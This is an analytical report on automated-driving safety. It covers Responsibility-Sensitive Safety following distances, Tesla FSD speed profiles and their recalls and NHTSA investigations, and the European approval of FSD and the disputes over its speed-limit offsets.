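When the gap falls below the minimum, the car behind may keep accelerating at up to a for the response time. It must then brake at b_min or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the one in front, as long as their assumptions hold. A crash can only happen after the gap has become too short, and the prescribed braking from that moment is always enough to prevent one. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirms this with a computer-checked proof that the rule for following is safe, and optimal under the model's assumptions.

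Hasuo (2022) points out in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* that RSS is more a set of conditions for checking whether driving is safe than a way of driving. It can therefore serve as a safety constraint, in a separate check that rejects any plan that brings the car too close to the vehicle ahead. Some controllers enforce the constraint with barrier functions, which restrict the car's movements as it nears the limit.

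### Choosing the assumptions

The formula's result depends heavily on the values assumed for its inputs. Lowering the rear car's guaranteed braking from 6 to 4 m/s² doubles the minimum distance at 30 m/s, from 39 to 79 m. The longer distance is a time gap of 2.6 seconds, longer than any setting in the California cars.

| Assumption changed | Minimum distance at 30 m/s | Time gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39 m | 1.3 s |
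| Car behind brakes at only 4 m/s² | 79 m | 2.6 s |
| Response time of 1 s | 60 m | 2.0 s |
| Car ahead may brake at 10 m/s² | 50 m | 1.7 s |
| Car ahead may stop instantly | 95 m | 3.2 s |
| Car behind does not accelerate during the response time | 34 m | 1.1 s |
| Both cars brake at 8 m/s² | 19 m | 0.6 s |

A maker could make a 1-second setting pass the check by assuming that its car always brakes at 7 m/s², which would reduce the minimum distance to 28 m. Users still could not override the constraint, but the maker would have loosened it to allow the setting.

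Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that a high b_max allows for harder braking by the car ahead but makes the car behind keep a longer gap. At the extreme, the car treats every vehicle ahead as if it could stop on the spot, and traffic no longer flows normally. The researchers conclude that regulators should set the values, which can differ between humans and machines and between dry, wet and icy roads. Mobileye has an interest in this, since agreed values would also establish when its customers' cars were not to blame for a crash. The argument is still sound, because other road users bear part of the risk and have no say in a manufacturer's settings.

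A regulator who takes up the suggestion has to make a social judgement as well as a technical one. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes RSS as an attempt to separate acceptable assertive driving from unacceptable aggressive driving, and calls this a social distinction because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Measurements can establish how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², but the regulator still has to decide what frequency is too high to ignore.

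IEEE 2846, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE in April 2022, names the assumptions about other road users that developers must consider in each of several traffic situations. IEEE's overview of the standard (2022) expresses these assumptions in symbols. When one car follows another, for example, the developer must assume some maximum braking by the vehicle ahead, but the developer supplies the figure. The figure should cover whatever is "reasonably foreseeable", which the standard defines as "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence".

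This definition can be interpreted in many ways. Braking at 10 m/s² is rare, but anyone with enough recordings could measure its frequency. IEEE's overview mentions a German rule under which an automated car may assume that vehicles ahead brake at no more than 10 m/s². With that value in the example above, the minimum becomes 50 m, which rules out the 1.5-second setting.

The standard also covers only the behaviour of other road users. Both b_min, the value that doubled the distance, and the response time describe the car's own brakes, tyres and software. A developer could therefore make a defensible assumption about the car ahead and still set too short a distance by being optimistic about its own car. IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system and leaves out perception errors, such as misjudging the distance to another car.

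Some evidence for the missing numbers is emerging. IEEE (2024) has issued IEEE 3321, a recommended practice for identifying and validating values. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) used recorded traffic in four situations to derive limits on how road users move, and left motorways, among other settings, for later work. Drivers seldom brake as hard as they can, so a few hours of uneventful recordings could wrongly suggest that cars never brake harder than 4 m/s². The capability of the brakes gives a more cautious figure, and the Korean expert in the UN working party noted that Regulation 157 took its deceleration values from the UN's braking regulation for cars.

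### Objections to the model

The most thorough criticism comes from within the project. Intel, which owned Mobileye and employed Weast, funded *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019). The paper confirms the formula for ordinary situations but identifies crashes that it misses, because the formula compares only where the two cars stop, and they can also collide while both are still moving.

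Suppose both cars travel at 20 m/s, the car ahead can brake at only 4 m/s² and the car behind at 8 m/s², and the car behind takes half a second to respond, without accelerating in that time. The car behind stops after 10 + 25 = 35 m and the car ahead after 50 m, so the formula allows a distance of zero. But the car ahead starts braking half a second earlier, and the gap shrinks by 1 m before the speeds match again, so a car following at less than 1 m would hit it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues exclude this case from their proof by assuming that the car ahead brakes harder than the car behind. Koopman and colleagues add a term that covers it, and the correction is small at equal speeds.

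Uncertainty about the brakes and the road is a much bigger problem. The braking ability of the car ahead is uncertain because its owner may have fitted better tyres or brakes. The following car's own braking ability is also partly uncertain. Brakes overheat, tyres wear down, a downhill slope lengthens the stopping distance, and a car in a bend needs some of its grip for turning. Even on the same road, one car may brake on a cleared track in the snow while the next brakes on ice.

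Koopman and colleagues calculated the minimum following distance for two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the car ahead can brake at up to 1 g (9.8 m/s²) and the car behind can reliably brake at 0.6 g or more, the distance is 40.5 m. It rises to 100 m if the car behind can reliably brake at only 0.3 g, and to 695 m, or 28 seconds, at 0.05 g on ice. Their highest figure, 727 m, is for a car ahead that brakes harder than 1 g, and matches the formula's result for one that stops instantly. Always keeping the worst-case distance would make a car unusable, but keeping a distance based on average conditions would be unsafe on ice.

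Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the conditions in which a car operates into many small segments, such as a flat dry motorway or a steep icy hill. Each segment has its own braking limits and minimum distance, and the proof of safety holds within it. The car estimates which segment it is in and switches when conditions change. For example, when the temperature is near freezing, it might switch to an icy segment before it reaches a bridge. Uncertainty remains, as they acknowledge, but only about whether the car has picked the correct segment. This helps engineers, who can test each segment separately, but it does not help if the car fails to detect ice.

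More recent work tries to adjust the values continuously. *VLM-CASE* (2026) notes that values calibrated to average human driving may be too lax for bad conditions and too strict for good ones, and proposes adapting the limits to the surroundings with a vision-language model, which interprets images together with text. *SafeCast* (2025), a system for predicting how traffic will move, infers the limits on braking and acceleration from the recent movements of surrounding vehicles. This makes its predictions more realistic, but inferring a safety constraint this way would be risky, because a driver who has been braking gently can suddenly brake hard.

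Another objection concerns how RSS assigns blame. It holds drivers responsible for a crash if they did not respond as the model prescribes. *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions* (2025) argues that this can wrongly blame drivers who help other road users by departing from the prescribed response. The original model partly addresses this by requiring drivers to avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. That rule covers a swerve that prevents a crash, but not every small courtesy that makes traffic safer.

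Some researchers find the distances too long. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates dangerous situations for testing automated cars, replaces them with shorter ones based on the physical limits of braking. But it treats the longer distances as desirable for cars on the road. Designers of a system with a gap button have particular reason to keep them, because drivers like the Californians who chose the shortest setting would spend most of their trips at the minimum distance.

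If the minimum gap changes with road conditions, the effect of the button changes too. A user who selects 1.5 seconds on a dry motorway gets 1.5 seconds. When rain reduces the braking the car can count on from 6 to 4 m/s², the car has to keep 2.6 seconds at the same speed, so the settings of 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 seconds all produce the same distance. The car could also slow down, which shortens the distance it needs. A driver who does not know the reason may think the button is broken, so the display should show when road conditions, rather than the driver's setting, determine the gap.

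## Tesla's speed profiles in the United States

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a Level 2 system despite its name, so the driver has to supervise it. Its driving presets, which Tesla calls speed profiles, adjust speed, lane changes and the general manner of driving together, whereas a gap button changes only one quantity. Tesla alters the profiles through software updates, which American regulators, unlike European ones, do not approve in advance. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, can investigate afterwards and press for a recall.

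### The function that rolled through stop signs

In October 2020, Tesla sent a small group of owners a test version of the software, FSD Beta, that could drive through some junctions without stopping at the stop sign. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which Tesla filed with the agency, lists seven conditions for this "rolling stop":

1. The driver had enabled the function in the FSD Beta Profile settings.
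2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph (9 km/h).
4. The software detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there either.
6. Visibility was sufficient.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

If any condition for a rolling stop was not met, the car came to a complete stop. Motor Authority reports that the driver also had to select the "Assertive" profile instead of "Chill" or "Average". According to CarExpert, Assertive kept a shorter gap to the car ahead and changed lanes more often. Tesla advertised the profile's rolling stops. A driver who only wanted more frequent lane changes therefore had to choose the profile that also allowed rolling stops, which are a traffic violation.

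Tesla met NHTSA twice in January 2022 and then recalled all 53,822 cars that had the software, using an update to disable the function. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote that "there were no safety issues". Insurance Journal (2022) reported his explanation that the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear. NHTSA pointed to the federal law against selling vehicles with defects.

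Musk had a point about the speed, since even at 5.6 mph, a car that responds within half a second and brakes at 8 m/s² stops in less than 2 m. But the conditions depended on what the software detected, so it treated a cyclist the cameras missed as absent. A full stop gives the driver and the cyclist more time to notice each other.

Tesla recalled the function as a safety defect before anyone was known to have been hurt, although the driver had chosen the profile, was supposed to be supervising and was legally responsible for stopping. The recall was formally voluntary, so no court tested the reasoning, but it shows that a setting can be recalled even when the driver has consented to it and is responsible for its use.

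A year later, Tesla recalled all 362,758 cars with FSD Beta. Fortune (2023) reported that the software could go straight from a turn-only lane, fail to stop completely and disregard speed limits.

### From Sloth to Mad Max

Speed profiles initially worked only on motorways. Version 12.5.6.2 extended them to any road with a limit of at least 50 mph, according to Teslarati's *Tesla FSD update makes speed profiles available on more roads*. Drivers could also set the speed themselves, for example by allowing the car to go 10 km/h above the limit.

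Version 14 of Full Self-Driving, released in October 2025, removed the driver's own speed setting and introduced a slow profile called Sloth. About a week later, version 14.1.2 added a fast profile called Mad Max. Electrek's *Tesla brings back ‘Mad Max’ ‘Full Self-Driving’ mode that ignores speed limits* quotes the release notes, which describe "higher speeds and more frequent lane changes than HURRY". Tesla had used the name before, in 2018, for more aggressive lane changes in Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system. From slowest to fastest, the profiles are now Sloth, Chill, Standard, Hurry and Mad Max.

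According to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9*, FSD determines the appropriate speed from several factors, including the driver's profile. TParts, a parts seller, reports in *Tesla FSD v14.2.2.5 Released* that the steering wheel's scroll wheel, which drivers had used to set an exact speed, now switches between profiles.

Less than a day after Tesla released Mad Max, Electrek reported sightings of cars in this mode rolling through stop signs and exceeding the speed limit by more than 15 mph. It is unclear whether Tesla intended the rolling stops. In 2020, rolling stops were a separate function with a list of conditions, which made them easy to identify and disable.

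### NHTSA's inquiry and investigation

On 24 October 2025, NHTSA announced that it was seeking information from Tesla about its Mad Max mode. The agency said the "human behind the wheel is fully responsible for driving the ...", Shepardson reported for Reuters. Tesla did not immediately comment. The week before, the company had reposted a social media message that praised the mode for weaving through traffic and recommended it to people running late.

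NHTSA had already opened a broader investigation on 7 October. *ODI Resume* (2025), the opening document from its Office of Defects Investigation, covers every Tesla equipped with FSD, an estimated 2,882,566 cars. The agency had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes with 23 injuries and no deaths. Mad Max did not yet exist when the investigation opened, so none of these reports can be evidence about it.

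Most of the reports involved cars that ran red lights or entered oncoming lanes. In six cases, a car ran a red light at a junction and crashed, and four of those crashes caused injuries. Several incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. At least some cars had stopped at the light and then set off again while it was still red.

NHTSA accepts that a Level 2 driver is responsible for obeying traffic law. It is therefore asking whether some of FSD's actions are so unexpected that they "forestall the driver's supervision". A car that accelerates from rest at 2 m/s² travels 4 m in the first two seconds, so a driver who takes that long to notice and brake may already be in the junction. Speeding usually leaves the driver more time to react. At 1 m/s², a car takes about eight seconds to go from 50 to 78 km/h, and the driver can watch the speed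 rise.

In December 2025, NHTSA sent Tesla a list of questions, *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025). By then the agency had 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a federal order and 4 media reports. The letter defines the suspected defect as a wrong response to traffic signals, signs or lane markings, or a failure to warn the driver in time. It names red lights, wrong-way driving, improper lane use and railway crossings, but not speeding, and it does not mention Mad Max.

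Tesla asked for more time, partly because it still had 8,313 records to review by hand, and NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for those records to 23 February. The investigation was still a preliminary evaluation in September 2026, with about 80 reports and no recall, according to 新浪网's *288万辆特斯拉被调查* (2026), an article on a Chinese news portal. A preliminary evaluation is the first stage of the agency's process, which can end there or lead to a deeper analysis or a recall. NHTSA has upgraded a separate FSD investigation, about poor visibility, to an engineering analysis.

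The inquiry into Mad Max seems to have no published result, and the mode was still available in July 2026. The 2022 recall gives NHTSA an argument against Mad Max, which is also a driver-selected option that can break traffic law. One difference is that Tesla had documented when the car would run a stop sign, whereas in the Mad Max release notes it promised higher speeds without giving a number.

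### One choice for speed and manner

In *Tesla ‘Full Self-Driving’ got me a speeding ticket* (2026), Fred Lambert, editor of the news site Electrek, describes the consequences of the change. He was showing FSD to two friends in Quebec with the profile set to Standard. Within two minutes, the car was doing 78 km/h in a 50 km/h zone, and a police officer stopped him. Under the old system, he would have allowed 15 km/h over the limit, so the car would have gone no faster than about 65 km/h.

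At a braking rate of 8 m/s², a car needs about 12 m to stop from 50 km/h, 20 m from 65 km/h and 29 m from 78 km/h. Lambert complained mainly about the ticket, but the extra speed also reduced his safety margin.

He wanted to keep Standard's behaviour with a lower top speed, but the menu doesn't allow this, and he found Sloth and Chill too slow and Hurry too fast. Someone who likes quick lane changes but wants to obey the speed limit has the same problem. Tesla's menu is a single scale with five positions, and no single scale could offer the mixture that Trende and colleagues' participants chose.

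Even the order of the profiles does not reliably predict speed. Teslarati found that Hurry in version 14.2.1 seemed to stay within 10 mph of the limit on motorways. Edphonse, a driver who used FSD for more than 1,200 miles of a trip, reports in *55 mph setting in a 45 mph zone* that he constantly switched profiles to stay near the limit. Teslarati's *Tesla’s AI lead doubles down on FSD’s speed strategy* describes a case in which Mad Max drove below the limit while the traffic ahead pulled away.

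| Profile | Speeds that users reported | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Sloth | Below the limit | Electrek |
| Chill | From 8 mph below the limit to 2 mph above it, on a motorway | Edphonse |
| Standard | 17 mph (28 km/h) above the limit, on a 50 km/h road | Electrek |
| Hurry | Apparently up to 10 mph above the limit, on motorways | Teslarati |
| Mad Max | More than 15 mph above the limit in October 2025; 3 mph below it in January 2026 | Electrek; Teslarati |

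These are anecdotes from different roads and software versions, and people are more likely to report a strange speed than an ordinary one. Still, they show that a driver can learn little from a profile's name about how fast the car will go on a given road.

The old setting let drivers limit the car's speed regardless of the other factors the software used to choose it. It was not a safety constraint, because drivers could set the limit to an illegal speed. In version 14, the profile is only one of several factors that determine speed. If the software weighs these factors against each other, fast traffic or an open road can outweigh a cautious profile unless there is also a fixed ceiling. Lambert writes that Tesla still lets drivers set a speed, but that exceeding it now only triggers a warning.

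Restoring the old allowance above the speed limit would work only if the car identifies the limit correctly. If it mistakes a 50 km/h zone for an 80 km/h zone, an allowance of 15 km/h would let it drive at 95 km/h. One Australian owner replied to Tesla that wrong speed zones were his main reason for switching FSD off. A fixed maximum speed would avoid this error, but the driver would have to change it whenever the speed limit changed.

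### Tesla's case for removing the setting

Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, defended the removal on 3 August 2026. He was replying to a well-known FSD tester who hoped the setting would never return, according to EVANNEX's *Tesla Just Confirmed Max Speed Control Is Not Coming Back to FSD*. "Max speed control is an anti pattern," he wrote, using a programmers' term for a popular solution that causes more trouble than it solves. He added that Tesla was working on "better learning of user's implied preferences". He did not say in the post what trouble the setting causes, but drivers have suggested some reasons.

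A fixed maximum speed can get in the way of ordinary manoeuvres. A user on an owners' forum gave the example of a car that is already at its maximum and needs to change lanes, while a second car in the next lane is slightly behind and going equally fast. Suppose both are doing 70 mph and the second car is 10 m back. A one-second gap at that speed is 31 m. If the first car may temporarily go 5 mph faster, it opens that gap in about ten seconds. Otherwise, it has to drop back and find space behind the other car, or stay in its lane.

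Surrounding traffic is another reason for flexibility. A car that keeps to 50 km/h while everyone else does 60 irritates the drivers behind it and encourages them to overtake. Lambert agrees with Tesla on this and thinks an automated car should be able to exceed the limit within reason.

A single number is also a crude description of what drivers want. Lambert is happy with 111 km/h on the motorway in Standard, but he says the right speed depends on the road, the conditions, local enforcement and the driver's tolerance for risk. Software that learned all this could save the driver from making the same correction every day. In July 2026, Musk announced that cars would remember each owner's interventions and adapt to personal preferences, according to *马斯克：特斯拉FSD将记住驾驶员操作习惯，实现个性化自动驾驶* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. He was replying to a complaint about FSD leaving a fast lane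 without good reason. The site expects the next major version, FSD 15, in late 2026 or early 2027.

Basu and colleagues' experiment gives this approach some support, because the students in it often failed to recognise their own driving, and people who misjudge how they drive may also choose their settings badly. The driver remains in charge and can turn the scroll wheel to a slower profile or press the brake if they dislike the speed. Both the law and NHTSA expect a Level 2 driver to do so.

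### The owners' reply

Critics mainly argue that Tesla picks the speed but the driver is held responsible and pays the fine. In August 2026, TechRadar's *'I wasn't driving. I had Autopilot on'* described a driver whom police in Parker, Colorado, stopped for going 64 mph in a 45 mph zone. He gave the excuse quoted in the title, and the police replied, "Driver assistance technology does not replace the driver." When Elluswamy rejected the maximum-speed setting, one owner answered that Tesla should then accept liability for speeding tickets.

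Lambert accepts that he was responsible for the car and must pay the ticket. He objects that Tesla holds him accountable for the speed after removing the tool he used to control it. A company that paid the fines would have a stronger reason to keep its cars from driving 78 km/h on a 50 km/h road.

Besides fines, a carmaker may have to pay damages after a crash. In August 2025, a Miami jury ordered Tesla to pay about $243 million over a crash in which a car with Autopilot engaged ran through a stop sign, killing one person and seriously injuring another. A federal judge later upheld the verdict, according to 新浪网. Tesla has consistently argued that drivers who fail to supervise the car are the main cause of such crashes.

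In October 2026, NHTSA began reviewing a petition about Tesla's estimated 1,000 Robotaxis, which operate without a supervising driver. The agency's *ODI Resume* (2026) records an allegation that the vehicles exceed the speed limit in active school zones, and lists four reports and no crashes. NHTSA has not yet decided whether to grant the petition. If the allegation is true, Tesla cannot attribute the speed to an owner's choice of profile.

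Owners also complain that they have to relearn the profiles after each update. On the same owners' forum, Dvldogg05 asked in *Can We Dictate Speed in FSD* whether any setting still controlled the speed. Another driver replied that each profile had its own allowance above the limit, and that these allowances were inconsistent and seemed to change with the software. This affects safety as well as convenience, because drivers who know what the Standard profile normally does can spot when it does something wrong, and an update can make that knowledge obsolete.

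Correcting the speed takes attention too. Teslarati's writer, who uses FSD for more than 72% of his miles, adjusts the profile constantly and still worries about tickets in Standard. The correction can also be uncomfortable: in version 14.2.1, changing from Mad Max to Hurry made the car brake abruptly. The Cybertruck driver from Florida rarely switched FSD off when he could set the speed, but says he now switches it off much more often. Lambert has largely stopped using it off the motorway. If FSD is safer than manual driving on those roads, as Tesla believes, these drivers lose that benefit because they can't set the speed.

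Learning from interventions would address some of these complaints, but it has two weaknesses that a maximum speed does not. The car has to drive too fast at least once before the driver can object, and it then has to infer why the driver objected. Someone may brake because 78 km/h feels unpleasant, because a police car is waiting ahead or because a child is standing by the road, and only the first reason is a general preference about speed. A driver who often presses the accelerator would teach the car to go faster, but the law limits how fast it may go.

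The critics are right that Tesla should at least offer an optional maximum-speed setting. Tesla could leave it off by default, keep learning from drivers who leave it off, and tell those who turn it on that it may delay a lane change. When that happens, the driver could wait or press the accelerator for a few seconds. The Sloth profile already drives below the speed limit, so Tesla can hardly object that a low maximum would make the car dangerously slow.

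### Crash data by profile

There appear to be no published crash figures for individual profiles. Tesla reports that its cars had driven more than 10 billion miles with FSD by May 2026. It also reports one major collision per 5.3 million miles, a rate it considers better than the human average. Critics respond that people use FSD disproportionately on easy roads. In *Article 39*, a page of safety evidence that includes tests in six European cities, Tesla breaks the comparison down by road type and acknowledges that drivers' choices about when to use the system may still distort it.

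Drivers choose their own profiles, which would distort the figures further. They may select Mad Max on an empty motorway, where crashes are rare, or when they are late and impatient. A fair comparison would need crash counts and mileage for each profile on each type of road, separated by software version because the profiles keep changing.

Teslas probably drive enough miles for a rough comparison of collision rates. If Mad Max accounted for 5% of another 10 billion miles, that would be 500 million miles. At Tesla's overall rate, we would expect about 94 major collisions over that distance. Chance would typically move this number up or down by about 10, so a rate 20% higher, or about 113 collisions, would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. Splitting the data by road and version would leave fewer crashes in each group, so only larger differences would be detectable.

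NHTSA may not get these figures from its questions to Tesla. The agency asked for 33 details about each reported incident, including the FSD version, the map version and the car's speed at the first warning, but not the speed profile. It also asked for vehicle logs and recordings of the central screen, which might reveal the profile in individual cases. It asked for total miles broken down by whether FSD was on or off, and by whether it was purchased, subscribed to or on a free trial, but not by speed profile. Without the miles driven in each profile, investigators could count the crashes in each but could not compare the risks.

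For now, the case against the faster profiles rests on general research about speed. Under the formula that IIHS applied to cruise control, fatal-crash risk rises about 10% for each extra mph, which compounds to roughly 60% for an extra 5 mph. That estimate assumes nothing else changes, but Mad Max also changes lanes more often, and FSD may avoid some crashes that a human driver would not. If Tesla published crashes and miles driven for each profile, researchers could measure the risk instead of estimating it.

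## Tesla's system under European and Chinese rules

In the European Union, unlike in the United States, a national authority must approve a driver-assistance system before customers may use it on the road. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, gave Tesla's FSD its first European approval in April 2026, for a version without the American speed profiles. European drivers instead set how far the car may exceed the speed limit. Authorities in several countries object to that setting, and by early December the EU's member states had not voted on EU-wide approval.

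### UN Regulation 171 and the Dutch approval

The relevant rule is UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which took effect on 22 September 2024. It covers "driver control assistance systems", which correspond to Level 2, whereas Regulation 157 covers a form of Level 3. The driver keeps full legal responsibility, according to Electrek's *Tesla gets FSD Supervised approved in the Netherlands*, and the manufacturer must guard against over-reliance with warnings that drivers can see, hear and feel.

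Regulation 171 also limits the car's sideways acceleration, and a system may not raise its own maximum speed above the limit it has detected. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN Regulation No. 171* lists competing proposals on speed limits from Germany, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) and two industry associations, all submitted within four weeks in August and September 2023, while the UN was drafting the rule.

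FSD does not comply with several of these restrictions. Tesla attributes this to FSD's neural network, which learned to drive by imitating people and does not fit "rules-based, deterministic regulations". The conflict is less fundamental than Tesla's explanation suggests, because engineers can limit a car's speed or acceleration however the software plans its driving, as Rothenhäusler and colleagues did with their comfort limits.

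Tesla therefore needed an exemption. Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval regulation lets an authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing requirements, provided the applicant shows that it is at least as safe. The approval is provisional and initially applies only in the country that grants it, but other member states may recognise it while they wait for an EU-wide vote. The Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026) reports that RDW granted FSD this approval on 10 April 2026. Ford had already used Article 39 for a system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways.

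RDW examined FSD for more than 18 months. In its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*, which followed a debate in the Dutch parliament in June, the agency says it carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own. Testing took more than 3,000 hours, on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and in extreme weather. RDW also compared data from 1.8 million km of driving with FSD in Europe to data from recent Teslas without FSD, and its experts checked Tesla's statistics. It now requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly.

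When RDW granted the approval, it called FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it said "at least as safe", which is the standard in Article 39 and is easier to support. By then, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million km with FSD "without any relevant incidents". If that means no major collisions, the true rate could still be as high as one per 8 million km at 95% confidence. Tesla reports one per 5.3 million miles (8.5 million km) for FSD overall. The Dutch record is therefore consistent with FSD being as safe there as Tesla says it is elsewhere, but the distance is too short to show that it is safer.

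### A percentage instead of a profile

The European version replaces the profiles with settings called "Max Speed" and "Max Speed Offset", according to Nedelea's *Tesla FSD Finally Reached Europe. Now Speed Limits May Slow Its Expansion*. The driver uses the offset to choose how far above the detected speed limit the car may go. A separate function, Contextual Max Speed, lets the system raise the maximum by itself to suit surrounding traffic. If the car cannot determine the limit, it displays its best estimate with a small question mark.

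Traficom explains that the offset can be up to 50% of the detected limit. The offset raises only the maximum speed, and the car still adapts to the situation instead of holding the higher speed constantly, as cruise control would. On Finnish motorways, the maximum speed with the offset never exceeds the national limit of 120 km/h.

| Detected limit | Ceiling with a 50% offset | Braking distance at the limit | Braking distance at the ceiling |
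|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 45 km/h | 4 m | 10 m |
| 50 km/h | 75 km/h | 12 m | 27 m |
| 80 km/h | 120 km/h | 31 m | 69 m |

The braking distances assume 8 m/s² on a dry road. At any speed, going 50% faster multiplies the distance by 2.25.

European drivers have a numerical control over speed, which Lambert found lacking in the American version. But they cannot choose a driving style, so someone who wants fewer lane changes has no profile to select. The speed ceiling matters more to people outside the car than the missing profiles do.

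### What Tesla asked for and the evidence it gave

Tesla requested five exemptions from Regulation 171. It supported most of the requests by comparing FSD with manually driven Teslas that have active safety features, such as automatic emergency braking.

| What Tesla wants FSD to be allowed to do | Main evidence | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Start manoeuvres itself and let drivers keep their hands off the wheel on motorways | 99% fewer minor collisions during lane changes | North America |
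| Do the same on other roads | 95% fewer minor collisions during lane changes; 40 to 69% fewer major collisions overall | North America |
| Start manoeuvres even if the driver seems inattentive | Only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes followed an attention warning within 7 seconds | North America |
| Exceed the limit on sideways acceleration | 55 to 75% fewer events of 3 m/s² or more | North America and Europe |
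| Raise its maximum speed above the detected limit | At or below the median speed of nearby traffic in 98% of 680 samples | Europe |

Much of this evidence comes from American customers, although RDW warns that the American and European versions are not comparable. Nedelea reports that Greece's transport ministry complained about data "from the other side of the Atlantic" but still expected FSD to reduce accidents considerably. RDW says its own comparison used European data.

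Tesla's European data are less uniform than the American figures. On European motorways and main roads, emergency braking activated far less often with FSD than in manually driven Teslas. On small local roads, it activated 37 times in about 54,000 miles with FSD. That is 683 activations per million miles, close to the 654 in manual driving, but with so few activations the true rate could be considerably higher or lower. Tesla also drove fixed routes in six European cities and counted how often the safety driver had to intervene. FSD passed more than 99% of the crosswalk tests but only 93% of the stop sign tests, where the driver intervened in 191 of 2,707.

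The request to start manoeuvres when the driver seems inattentive has the weakest support. Only 2.5% of lane changes came shortly after a warning, but that is still about 13 million. To show that these were safe, Tesla would have to report their collision rate separately. Tesla also reports that more than 90% of drivers in its European test cars checked a mirror, a window or the screen before the car crossed the lane marking. Those drivers were trained employees, so customers may check less often.

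#### Sideways acceleration

Tesla's European FSD test cars exceeded the regulatory threshold of 3 m/s² much less often than customers who drove themselves. On motorways, the FSD cars exceeded it 7 times per 1,000 miles and the customers 29 times. On other roads, the rates were 304 and 1,087. The FSD cars therefore exceeded the threshold about once every 5 km on those roads, although Tesla says FSD "already rarely exceeds the regulatory threshold".

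A car can easily reach the 3 m/s² threshold in town. In a roundabout with a radius of 20 m, it exceeds the threshold at 28 km/h. Most passengers would notice, since 3 m/s² is well above the level that participants in de Winkel and colleagues' simulator study called "terrible".

The comparison with human drivers also does not show whether FSD with the exemption is at least as safe as a system that obeys the limit, which is the test under Article 39. To show that, Tesla would need to compare FSD with and without the limit on the same roads. The roundabout tests, which FSD passed 98.9% of the time, are more relevant. But FSD passed if the safety driver had no need to intervene, and a driver may well let a car take a roundabout too fast.

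Tesla argues that the restrictions prevent FSD from taking intuitive and safe actions. That is a reasonable case for an emergency exception, as with any comfort limit, because a car swerving around a child should be able to exceed 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration. It does not justify faster cornering on an ordinary trip. An exemption covering both situations would remove a limit that protects passengers' comfort and the car's grip on a wet road.

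#### Speed above the detected limit

For the speed exemption, Tesla randomly selected 708 moments when a test car in Europe was exceeding the detected limit because the system had raised its own maximum. It then removed those in which the car or the traffic was moving slower than 25 km/h. In 668 of the remaining 680, the car drove no faster than the median vehicle nearby. In the other 12, it was slightly faster than the median but never faster than the fastest vehicle. Tesla concludes that the function corrects wrongly detected limits without causing excessive speeding.

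The samples support a narrower conclusion because each one had to include at least one other vehicle ahead or behind, travelling in the same direction. A car following another cannot drive faster than it for long, so some of the agreement with traffic was almost guaranteed. The samples excluded empty streets, where only the software limits the speed.

Tesla also compared the car's speed with that of the traffic rather than with the posted limit. Suppose the system detects a limit of 50 km/h while the traffic is doing 65 and the car 63. The system has corrected its own mistake if the sign says 70, but the car is speeding with the rest of the traffic if the sign says 50. Both cases count equally in favour of the exemption, and Tesla's figures do not show how common each one was.

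### Whether the speed limit is a fixed constraint

The most direct objection came from the Swedish Transport Administration. In a letter of 30 April 2026, it told the EU committee that handles vehicle approvals to vote against FSD unless Tesla removed the system's ability to exceed speed limits. It wrote that letting automated systems exceed them systematically "risks undermining both the legal framework and the expected safety benefits of vehicle automation". A different body, the Swedish Transport Agency, casts Sweden's vote, according to the Reuters report on the letter carried by Claims Journal (2026). The agency had raised its own concerns with Tesla and RDW but had not decided on a position in June. Finland and Norway were also worried about speeding.

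Traficom gives the fullest account of Tesla's reasons for the offset. The system sometimes misreads the speed limit and would then drive too slowly unless the driver could raise the maximum speed. Tesla also argues that a car keeping strictly to the limit can disrupt traffic when everyone else is speeding. Traficom accepts that the offset helps in such situations but notes that it also lets drivers speed deliberately. Speeding is common in Finland, so the agency expects it to be common with FSD too. It also doubts whether software that learns from examples can cope with unusually high speeds it was never trained for.

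The countries that approved FSD mostly say that the driver is responsible. Denmark's road authority says this includes keeping to speed limits, and an Estonian official cited the driver's responsibility as the reason for approving FSD despite concerns about speeding. RDW also says the driver "remains responsible and must always remain in control". Tesla takes the same position, according to Nedelea, and tells drivers in its manual not to rely on the system alone for speed limits.

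There is a reason to forbid percentage offsets in FSD even though, as Traficom notes, drivers can already break the limit with ordinary cruise control. A cruise-control driver sets one speed and has to choose again when the limit changes. With a percentage offset, the driver decides once, and the car then "systematically", to use Sweden's word, sets a new maximum speed above the limit on every street it enters, including streets where the driver would never have chosen to speed.

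ETSC's *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026) goes further than Sweden by asking member states to reject both the offset and Contextual Max Speed. The legal status of the two functions differs because Tesla requested an exemption that covers Contextual Max Speed, which lets the system raise the speed on its own, but none of its five requests mentions an offset chosen by the driver. If ETSC is right that the offset breaches the rules, Tesla must either get another exemption or remove the offset.

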